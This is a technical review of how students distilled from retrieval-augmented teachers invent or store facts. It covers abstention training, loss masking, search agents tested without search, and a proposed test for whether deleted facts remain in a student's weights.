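Some students of teachers with documents appear to invent less. Zhu, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *RA2FD*, trained dialogue students that beat earlier dialogue systems without retrieval by an average of 33% on a measure of faithfulness. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LegalOne*, built Chinese legal models that outperform much larger general models on legal tasks. By contrast, the student that Kamal, Zaman and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Distillation for Bangladesh Legal Context*, trained on Bangladeshi law did badly once they removed its search system. The studies differ in almost every respect that matters here:

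| Student | Source of the teacher's text | Measure | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | A search | Share of statements that are true | The same model trained on its own text |
| Dialogue | The right passage, supplied | Words shared with that passage | Models trained on human replies, and earlier systems |
| Chinese law | Legal documents, turned into worked reasoning | Scores on legal tasks | Other models, many of them larger |
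| Bangladeshi law | A search | Words shared with the teacher's answer | An undistilled model with search |

In the dialogue study, the teacher read the right passage and wrote several replies for each turn of a conversation. The researchers ranked the replies by fluency and by overlap with the passage. The student learned to write the teacher's replies and also trained on a contrastive loss, which penalises it unless it gives each better reply $m$ a higher probability than each worse reply $n$ by some margin $\rho$:

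$$\max\{0,\ \rho - (\ell_m - \ell_n)\}$$

where $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. The table gives word overlap with the right passage, on a scale from 0 to 100, for customer-service conversations. Each row adds one step to the row above.

| Training | BART | Llama 2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human replies | 34.2 | 35.6 | 34.9 |
| Plus training on the list of common questions and answers | 36.6 | 38.3 | 37.5 |
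| Plus the teacher's replies instead of human ones | 41.4 | 43.9 | 45.7 |
| Plus the contrastive loss | 43.5 | 47.0 | 48.3 |

The contrastive loss accounts for 2 to 3 points of the gain, and the teacher's replies account for most of the rest. Human replies were fluent but contained few facts, so they were a weak baseline.

The measure also penalizes factual errors only lightly. A reply that gives the wrong closing time for a hotel restaurant can share every other word with the passage and still score well. If Lin and colleagues had scored their biographies by word overlap with Wikipedia, the student trained on retrieval-augmented text might have looked like the better one.

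The customer-service students had also trained on the same questions and answers that the conversations drew on, whereas the biography students were tested on new people. Zhu and colleagues also tested conversations about Wikipedia topics. On topics like those in training, the students closed 71% to 81% of the gap between ordinary fine-tuning and live search. On new topics they closed only 20% to 50%, so at least some of the benefit came from training on the subject.

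LegalOne is weaker evidence about invention. One stage of its training uses an automated workflow to turn legal documents into step-by-step reasoning. If such a rewrite also removes references to the source text, the student won't learn to cite a passage it can't see, but it still won't know a statute it failed to store. LegalOne's good scores probably also come from earlier training on about 100 billion tokens, 60% of them legal, including paraphrases of the same material. This gave the model many more exposures to each fact than a set of answers from a teacher would.

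The setup for the Bangladeshi student model is closer to the one in the biography study. A teacher with 9 billion parameters searched 36,029 passages of law and answered questions another model had written about them. The student, with 2 billion parameters, trained on 9,429 of these answers and on the teacher's 50 most probable tokens at each position. Kamal and colleagues then scored answers to 50 other questions with ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words, not necessarily adjacent, that an answer shares with the teacher's.

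| Model | ROUGE-L | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Undistilled, with search | 0.232 | not reported |
| Student, without search | 0.112 | 411 |
| Student, with search | 0.472 | 199 |

Without search, the student wrote twice as much and its answers matched the teacher's far less. Kamal and colleagues describe these answers as fluent but factually ungrounded, which is plausible, but extra length also lowers the score. The teacher's answers averaged about 44 words, while the student's 411 tokens are roughly 300 words. Under the usual form of ROUGE-L, an answer of that length would score only about 0.26 even if it contained the teacher's entire answer. A lawyer rated the student's answers highly, but only those written with search, and no one counted false statements in the answers written without it.

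The study also did not test the undistilled model without search, so it can't show whether distillation made invention better or worse. The results do show that the student's answers resembled the teacher's mostly because of search.

Filtering the training data may have encouraged the student to make up answers. The filter discarded the 35% of the teacher's answers that were very short or contained phrases such as "does not provide", which the teacher wrote when its passages did not settle the question. The student therefore saw few examples, if any, of the teacher writing that it could not answer.

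A clearer exception is *PrismRAG* (2025), which fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B with search results in its input. The tuned model made up less than the original on all four question sets it answered without documents. Unlike a closed-book student, it had documents during training, so it never had to state a fact that was missing from its input. This suggests that training on retrieved text is harmless, or even helpful, when the model can check each answer against the text.

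### Leaving out what the student does not know

The simplest way to avoid training on unfamiliar facts is to let the student write its own answers. In their main experiment, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 70B on 3,200 instructions with answers written by people. They then fine-tuned a second model on the same instructions, but for the 1,013 that called for facts, they replaced the human answers with ones the model had written before fine-tuning. False statements per biography fell from 26.8 to 19.5, while true ones fell only from 21.1 to 19.9. The second model did about as well as the first on a general test of following instructions.

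A student's own text can contain errors, though, and training on it can reinforce them. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, trained six models by reinforcement learning on factual questions, with a reward for a correct final answer. The reasoning before a correct answer often contained false statements. After training, the models chose these statements in multiple-choice tests more often, by an average of 4.8 points, compared with 0.2 points for false statements about questions that were not in training. The models were just as likely to retain statements they had retracted a few lines later. They also became less likely to abstain when asked about the same facts. A developer who trains a student on its own answers therefore has to check all of the text, including any reasoning.

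A student that trains only on its own answers also learns no new facts, which defeats the purpose of having a teacher that searches. Removing every unknown fact from the teacher's answers has the same drawback. Gekhman and colleagues found that removing unknown facts prevented most of the decline over 50 passes, but made almost no difference when they stopped training early, because by then the model had learned few of them.

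Kaplan and colleagues looked for a way to add new facts without losing old ones. They trained the model on known facts for one pass, saved a frozen copy, and then added a penalty for drifting away from that copy:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(p_{\text{copy}} \,\|\, p_S\right)$$

They call this self-distillation. The frozen copy has no documents, so it only keeps the student's predictions close to what they were before. The table gives results for Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters.

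| Training | New facts learned (%) | Old facts still correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 94.6 | 78.0 |
| Only the attention layers | 1.0 | 93.1 |
| Self-distillation | at least 93 | 91 |
| Known facts only | none | 95.8 |

Training only the attention layers, which move information between tokens, protected the old facts by preventing the model from learning the new ones. Self-distillation protected the old facts nearly as well while still letting the model learn new ones, so it is the only remedy in this group that suits a developer who wants the student to learn from documents. But the test covered only facts that the model had known well from the start, so it doesn't show whether the student would still invent details about an unfamiliar person.

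Soft targets may slightly reduce hallucination. *Smoothing Out Hallucinations* (2025) found that students trained on broad instruction data hallucinated less in most tests when they learned from a teacher's probabilities than when they learned from hard targets. But a teacher that has just read the answer may give it a probability close to 1, and its soft targets would then contain almost no uncertainty for the student to learn.

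### Training the student to abstain

The remaining option is to teach the student to say that it does not know. Gekhman and colleagues used a training set in which half the facts were unknown to the model, and replaced the answers in that half with "I don't know". The table gives their results converted to shares of all test questions.

| Training | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | "I don't know" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
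| True answers, stopped early | 43.0 | 57.0 | 0 |
| Relabelled, stopped early | 36.3 | 22.4 | 41.3 |
| True answers, 50 passes | 38.8 | 61.2 | 0 |
| Relabelled, 50 passes | 34.4 | 21.2 | 44.4 |

With early stopping, relabelling reduced right answers by 6.7 points and wrong answers by 34.6 points. This is a good tradeoff for most uses, and longer training worsened it only slightly.

The "I don't know" labels have to match what the student knows. Kang and colleagues trained one model to say "I don't know" to unfamiliar trivia questions and another to say it equally often to randomly chosen questions. The first model abstained more as questions became less familiar, while the second abstained at about the same rate whether or not it knew the answer.

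Distillation makes this matching harder. Before training, the facts the student does not know include all the new ones the teacher is meant to teach, so relabelling them would prevent the student from learning them. A developer could distil first, test the student on each fact, and then train it to abstain on those it missed. No study covered here has tried this with a retrieving teacher. The extra round might also overwrite some of the facts the student had just learned, as later training often does.

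Rewards offer another way to set the threshold. Kang and colleagues gave a model 2 points for a right answer, −3 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If the model's chance of being right is $p$, answering pays only when

$$2p - 3(1-p) > 0$$

or when $p$ is above 60%. The model learned to abstain on unfamiliar questions. When abstaining also cost 3 points, guessing was never worse than abstaining, and the model guessed.

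In a long answer, the student has to leave out only the doubtful details, because abstaining altogether would also lose what it does know. Kang and colleagues scored each statement in a similar way, using a second model to predict the scores. A scoring model trained on another model's text overrated claims about unfamiliar subjects. One trained on text from the student's base model gave such claims lower scores, because its training examples on unfamiliar subjects were mostly wrong and had low scores.

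| Training | True statements in biographies (%) | True statements in plot summaries (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 47 | 45 |
| Rewards from the ordinary scoring model | 53 | 54 |
| Rewards from the cautious scoring model | 64 | 80 |

When asked about *Sam and Friends*, an early television puppet show, the ordinary model described a small yellow dog who lives with a boy named Jimmy. The model trained with cautious rewards described the show as a series of short films featuring puppets. This answer is shorter and much closer to the truth.

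A retrieval-augmented teacher already produces some refusals, like the ones the Bangladeshi project discarded. Keeping them would take no extra work and would give the student examples of saying "I don't know". But the teacher refuses when its search fails, and the student may have learned those facts but not others that the search found easily. The refusals would therefore resemble the randomly placed ones in the trivia experiment, unless the developer also checked them against what the student has learned.

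## Whether hiding the retrieved text keeps facts out of the weights

Some teachers search several times before they answer, and developers often train the student on the whole record, including the search queries, the retrieved passages, the reasoning and the final answer. They usually leave the passages out of the training loss. A student that learns to search this way can still learn many of the facts in the passages, because the rest of the record repeats them and is included in the loss.

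### What a loss mask covers

Loss masking gives each token in the record a weight $M_i$, which is 0 for tokens in a retrieved passage and 1 for tokens the teacher wrote:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{\sum_i M_i}\sum_i M_i \log p_S(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

*R1-Searcher++* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) masks the retrieved passages because the search system supplies them, so the model doesn't need to learn to write them. The table shows how this masking affects a short record.

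| Part of the record | Text | In the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What did Peru's president study at university? | No |
| First query | president of Peru | Yes |
| First passage | Martín Vizcarra took office in March 2018, after Pedro Pablo Kuczynski resigned. | No |
| Second query | Martín Vizcarra university degree | Yes |
| Second passage | Vizcarra, a former governor of Moquegua, studied civil engineering. | No |
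| Reasoning | The president is Vizcarra, who studied civil engineering. | Yes |
| Answer | Civil engineering | Yes |

The mask removes Kuczynski, Moquegua and the date from the student's targets, but it leaves Vizcarra's name and his degree in two places each.

A mask controls which tokens the student is trained to predict, but the student can still read the masked tokens. When it trains on the second query, the first passage is in its input, so it can copy the name and has little need to store it. The same is true of any document left in the training prompt. If the developer removes the passages from the record instead, nothing in the input mentions the man named in the second query, so the student has to store his name to predict it. Removing the passages should therefore put more of the facts the teacher used into the weights than masking them does.

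### Training on rewritten answers in R1-Searcher++

Song and colleagues put this to use. Their system is a search agent built on Qwen2.5-7B, and they wanted it to remember what it found so that it would search less. During reinforcement learning, they added these steps:

1. The agent answers a training question, searching Wikipedia when it chooses to.
2. If the answer is correct, the researchers extract the retrieved passages from the record.
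3. A separate model reads the question and the passages and writes out reasoning that reaches the answer without a search.
4. If that answer is also correct, the agent trains on the question and the rewritten reasoning, with no passages in its input.

The rewriting model is in effect a teacher with retrieved documents, and the last step trains a closed-book student on hard targets. The agent could still search during the tests, so they were not closed-book. The table gives the share of answers that another language model judged correct and the average number of searches per question. Full training also rewarded answering correctly with fewer searches.

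| Training | Bamboogle (%) | Searches | Musique (%) | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 59.2 | 1.74 | 32.8 | 2.06 |
| No rewritten answers | 57.2 | 1.84 | 29.4 | 2.09 |
| No reward for fewer searches | 56.8 | 1.91 | 32.4 | 2.37 |
| Neither | 54.4 | 1.92 | 31.2 | 2.40 |

Song and colleagues conclude that the agent turned retrieved content into internal knowledge. The results are weak evidence for this. An agent that had stored many of the facts it needed should have searched noticeably less, but training on the rewritten answers cut searches by only 0.10 per question on Bamboogle and 0.03 on Musique. The training questions also came from two other datasets, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. All four datasets draw largely on Wikipedia-style general knowledge, so some facts may overlap, but nobody counted how many. The rewritten answers also provided extra examples of correct multi-step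 reasoning, which alone could raise accuracy.

The gains are also small. Bamboogle has 125 questions, so a 2-point gain is two or three questions, and the 3.4-point gain on Musique is 17 questions out of 500. Without the reward for fewer searches, the rewritten answers added only 1.2 points on Musique.

Testing whether the agent stored the facts would require switching off its search tool, asking it about the passages behind its rewritten answers, and comparing its results with those of an agent that skipped the rewriting step. The only closed-book scores reported are for the untrained model, which got 17.6% on Bamboogle and 6.2% on Musique.

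### Hints removed from an agent's record

*Fine-tuning with RAG for Improving LLM Learning of New Skills* removed the retrieved text from the record entirely. Its agents did simulated household chores described in text, or shopped in a simulated online store. GPT-4o read the agents' failed attempts and wrote short hints, such as to open a container before putting something inside it. The teacher received three relevant hints at the start of each task. One student trained on the teacher's successful attempts with the hints removed, and another trained on successful attempts made without hints.

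The household scores are the percentage of tasks completed, and the shopping scores run from 0 to 100.

| Task and model size | Untrained | Untrained, with hints | Trained on attempts without hints | Trained on hinted attempts, hints deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household, 14 billion | 79.9 | 82.1 | 85.5 | 91.0 |
| Household, 7 billion | 26.5 | 71.3 | 62.7 | 73.9 |
| Shopping, 14 billion | 60.9 | 67.1 | 72.1 | 72.4 |
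| Shopping, 7 billion | 28.1 | 18.5 | 54.4 | 61.0 |

The students almost certainly learned procedures here. The hints used placeholders such as "{object}" instead of names, and the household tests took place in rooms the students had not seen, where memorised facts about training rooms would be useless. The teacher's actions still reflect a hint after it is deleted, because an agent told to open containers first will open the fridge before putting an apple in it. Likewise, the next query still reflects a deleted passage about Vizcarra.

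Some of the improvement probably doesn't come from the content of the hints. In the shopping task, hints made the smaller teacher worse, yet its student beat the one trained on attempts made without hints. Keeping only high-scoring attempts may explain this. In the household tasks, a teacher that succeeds more often also gives its student more successful attempts to train on. Each result comes from a single run.

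Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, gave the teacher a stronger model's actions on customer-service tasks, in some versions with details such as a customer's name, which is closer to giving it facts. But they tested the student on other tasks, where that name was no use, so its gains again reflect skill more than recall of facts.

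### Similar gains from irrelevant hidden text

A student can improve even when the text that only the teacher sees is unrelated to the question. In on-policy self-distillation for mathematics, the teacher usually has the correct solution in its input. In *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*, Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026) instead gave the teacher the solution to a different problem and told it about the mismatch. The table shows the average accuracy of Qwen3-8B on three mathematics competitions.

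| Competition | Untrained (%) | Teacher saw the right solution (%) | Teacher saw another problem's solution (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 28.47 | 45.00 | 55.83 |
| AIME 2025 | 20.97 | 32.15 | 42.85 |
| HMMT 2025 | 11.81 | 16.18 | 25.56 |

Across three model sizes and these three competitions, the irrelevant solution did better than the right one in eight of nine cases and nearly matched it in the ninth. *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (2026) cites other comparisons that also found gains without the right solution. The hidden text still matters, because using solved physics problems lowered accuracy and made many answers repeat endlessly.

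Hao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation*, went further and replaced the solution with a general instruction. Telling the teacher to reason briefly raised the student's mean accuracy by 17.5 points, compared with 10.6 points for the correct solution. Telling it to question every step raised accuracy by only 1.7 points. The instructions that worked best also made the teacher's predictions more certain, so the student may mainly have learned to settle on an approach and finish. The effect did not extend to programming problems, where solutions to other problems left the average score almost unchanged (12.98% before training and 12.96% after).

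Facts are different, because a general instruction can't convey an arbitrary fact such as who coaches an invented person. Hao and colleagues also tested 32 made-up facts, such as "Sne's coach is Cour", which they showed only to the teacher. A student trained on the teacher's text quickly learned all of them. A student trained on its own text learned the short answers first and the longest ones last, much as Cho and colleagues found with random codes. A student can therefore store facts in its weights even when only the teacher was shown them.

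When the facts are real, a student model may get better at answering questions about a company's documents partly because it has learned to give short, confident answers.

### Search agents with search switched off

Search agents can answer many search questions from their weights alone. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports tests of six models on BrowseComp, a set of questions that normally require long web searches. Without tools, MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of the questions correctly in at least one of four attempts, and the weakest model answered 20.4%.

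The models' ability to answer without search can't be traced to distillation. They were pretrained on enormous amounts of text before being trained to search, and the paper attributes their answers to broad knowledge from that stage. It did not compare any model before and after training on search records. The researchers also wrote 335 new questions that depend on little-known facts from the previous 90 days, and every model they tested scored below 2% on these without search. But facts that recent would be missing from the weights whether the older knowledge came from pretraining or from a teacher, so this result doesn't show which was the source.

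The same work shows why search has to be off during a test of stored facts. When the researchers left the search tool on but removed every document that supported the right answer, MiniMax M2.5's score fell from 44.5% to 8.0%, and the average over six models fell from 26.1% to 6.2%. The models' weights had not changed, but searching without success led them to miss answers they could have given from memory. A developer who deletes some documents and then tests a student with its search tool on could wrongly conclude that the facts are gone from the weights.

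Search records also contain facts that no search returned. In *LiveBrowseComp*, more than half of the agents' queries started from something in the model's own reasoning rather than a retrieved document. A teacher that has memorized who leads Peru may skip the first search and begin with "Martín Vizcarra university degree". The student then trains on that name with no passage to copy it from, and masking the retrieved text doesn't change this. Masked training may therefore transfer facts the teacher had memorized more effectively than facts it retrieved, although nobody appears to have tested this.

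*Avoiding What Your Teacher Already Knows* describes a way to collect records in which the teacher relies more on search. The researchers built each question by following links from one person, place or thing to the next. They had the teacher label each candidate as familiar or unfamiliar, and added only the unfamiliar ones. To check that these labels were meaningful, they tested three teachers without search on questions whose starting point was familiar or unfamiliar.

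| Teacher | Correct, familiar starting point (%) | Correct, unfamiliar starting point (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 44.1 | 35.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 44.3 | 27.0 |
| Kimi-K3 | 84.2 | 57.0 |

Students trained on records built this way beat students trained on the same number of ordinary records by 6 to 8 points on 130 BrowseComp questions. They had search tools during the test, and their teachers had searched more in the selected records, so the students probably became better at searching. The result provides little evidence about which facts they stored.

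The method is still useful for studying storage because it removes many, but not all, of the questions the teacher could already answer without documents. Kimi-K3 answered 57% of the questions that started from something it had labeled unfamiliar. A researcher who wants to trace facts from documents into a student should also test the teacher on each finished question without documents and drop the ones it gets right.

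### Models that look facts up

Masking can keep facts out of the weights if it is part of training from the start and the model can always look the facts up. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) built models this way in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*. Later work calls them limited memory language models. Another model first inserted a database lookup at each specific fact, such as Napoleon's place of birth, in about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia. The new model learned to write the lookups, but the loss excluded the values they returned. The database held 54.6 million facts.

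A model with 382 million parameters, using its database, wrote biographies that scored 31.9% for accuracy. An ordinary model of the same size, trained on the same text, scored 14.0%, and Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters scored 34.0%.

*Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models* examines what such a model can still answer after someone deletes a fact from the database. The researchers put each question to the 382-million-parameter model in three conditions:

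- with the full database
- with the fact deleted and lookup still on
- with the fact deleted and lookup off

In 12,228 tests with lookup off, the model gave the deleted answer about 13 times (0.11%). With lookup on, it did so more often, at a rate that depended on what else was in the database. The researchers used the model's own database and four kinds of small ones they built.

| Database | Correct before deletion (%) | Correct after deletion, lookup on (%) |
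|---|---|---|
| The model's own | about 46 | 0.7 |
| Each fact stored once | about 33 | 3.7 |
| Facts stored under other names | about 33 | 6.2 |
| Similar facts with different answers added | about 46 | 7.2 |
| Other facts with the same answer added | about 33 | 13.6 |

For example, after the researchers deleted the entry for the capital of the United States, the model could still find Washington, D.C., in an entry for the seat of the US government. Most of the facts that survived deletion were still in the database, so a more thorough search for related entries could have removed them.

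The 0.11% figure may be too low. The researchers kept a setting that makes the model more likely to start a lookup, so with lookup off, the model may have tried to consult the database when it could have answered from memory. They also tested only one small model. But small models can store facts from Wikipedia. In the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, the ordinary model of this size began its answer correctly for 34.5% of statements with a missing fact. So the near-zero result probably comes mostly from how the model was trained.

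A distilled closed-book student has neither of these protections, because its weights already hold many facts before distillation starts and it has to produce new ones without retrieved text to copy from.

### A deletion test for a distilled student

A developer can adapt the audit's design to a student of a retrieval-augmented teacher by adding a closed-book baseline and a control student whose teacher read unrelated documents.

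1. Before distillation, the developer asks the student about each fact without documents, in several wordings, and sets aside the facts it knows.
2. The developer trains the student as planned, and trains the control student on the same number of records about other subjects.
3. The developer deletes the source documents, any other documents that state the same facts, and the saved training records, whose queries and reasoning repeat them.
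4. The developer questions both students with search off, in the same wordings as before.
5. If the student will have a search tool in use, the developer questions it again with search on.

Let $N$ be the set of new facts. For each fact $f$, let $S(f)$ be 1 if the distilled student answers correctly with search off and 0 if it does not, and let $K(f)$ be the same for the control student. The share of new facts that distillation put within the student's reach is then about

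$$\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{f \in N}\left[S(f) - K(f)\right]$$

Suppose the developer starts with 1,000 facts and the original student knows 80 of them. Of the other 920, the distilled student answers 360 correctly and the control student 25. Subtracting the control student's 25 gives an estimate of 335 out of 920, or 36%. If the distilled student gets another 40 right with search on, the document store probably still contains those facts.

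Wording matters because a model can recall a fact when asked one way but not another. In the audit, a word-overlap score with the full database ranged from about 17% to about 57% across six wordings. A distilled student should also be asked reversed and two-step questions. The average over wordings is a fair measure for a developer who wants a useful student. Someone who has asked a company to erase personal data cares whether any wording still gets the student to reveal it, so in that case $S(f)$ should be 1 if the student answers even one wording correctly. More wordings also give the student more chances to guess correctly, which is another reason to ask the control student every question.

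No published study seems to have run this test on a student of a retrieval-augmented teacher. If the student fails with search off but succeeds with search on, the remaining copies of the fact are in the document store, and deleting them should be enough. If it succeeds with search off, the fact is in the weights, and the developer has to retrain the student without the records that contained it or rely on an unlearning method that may leave traces.
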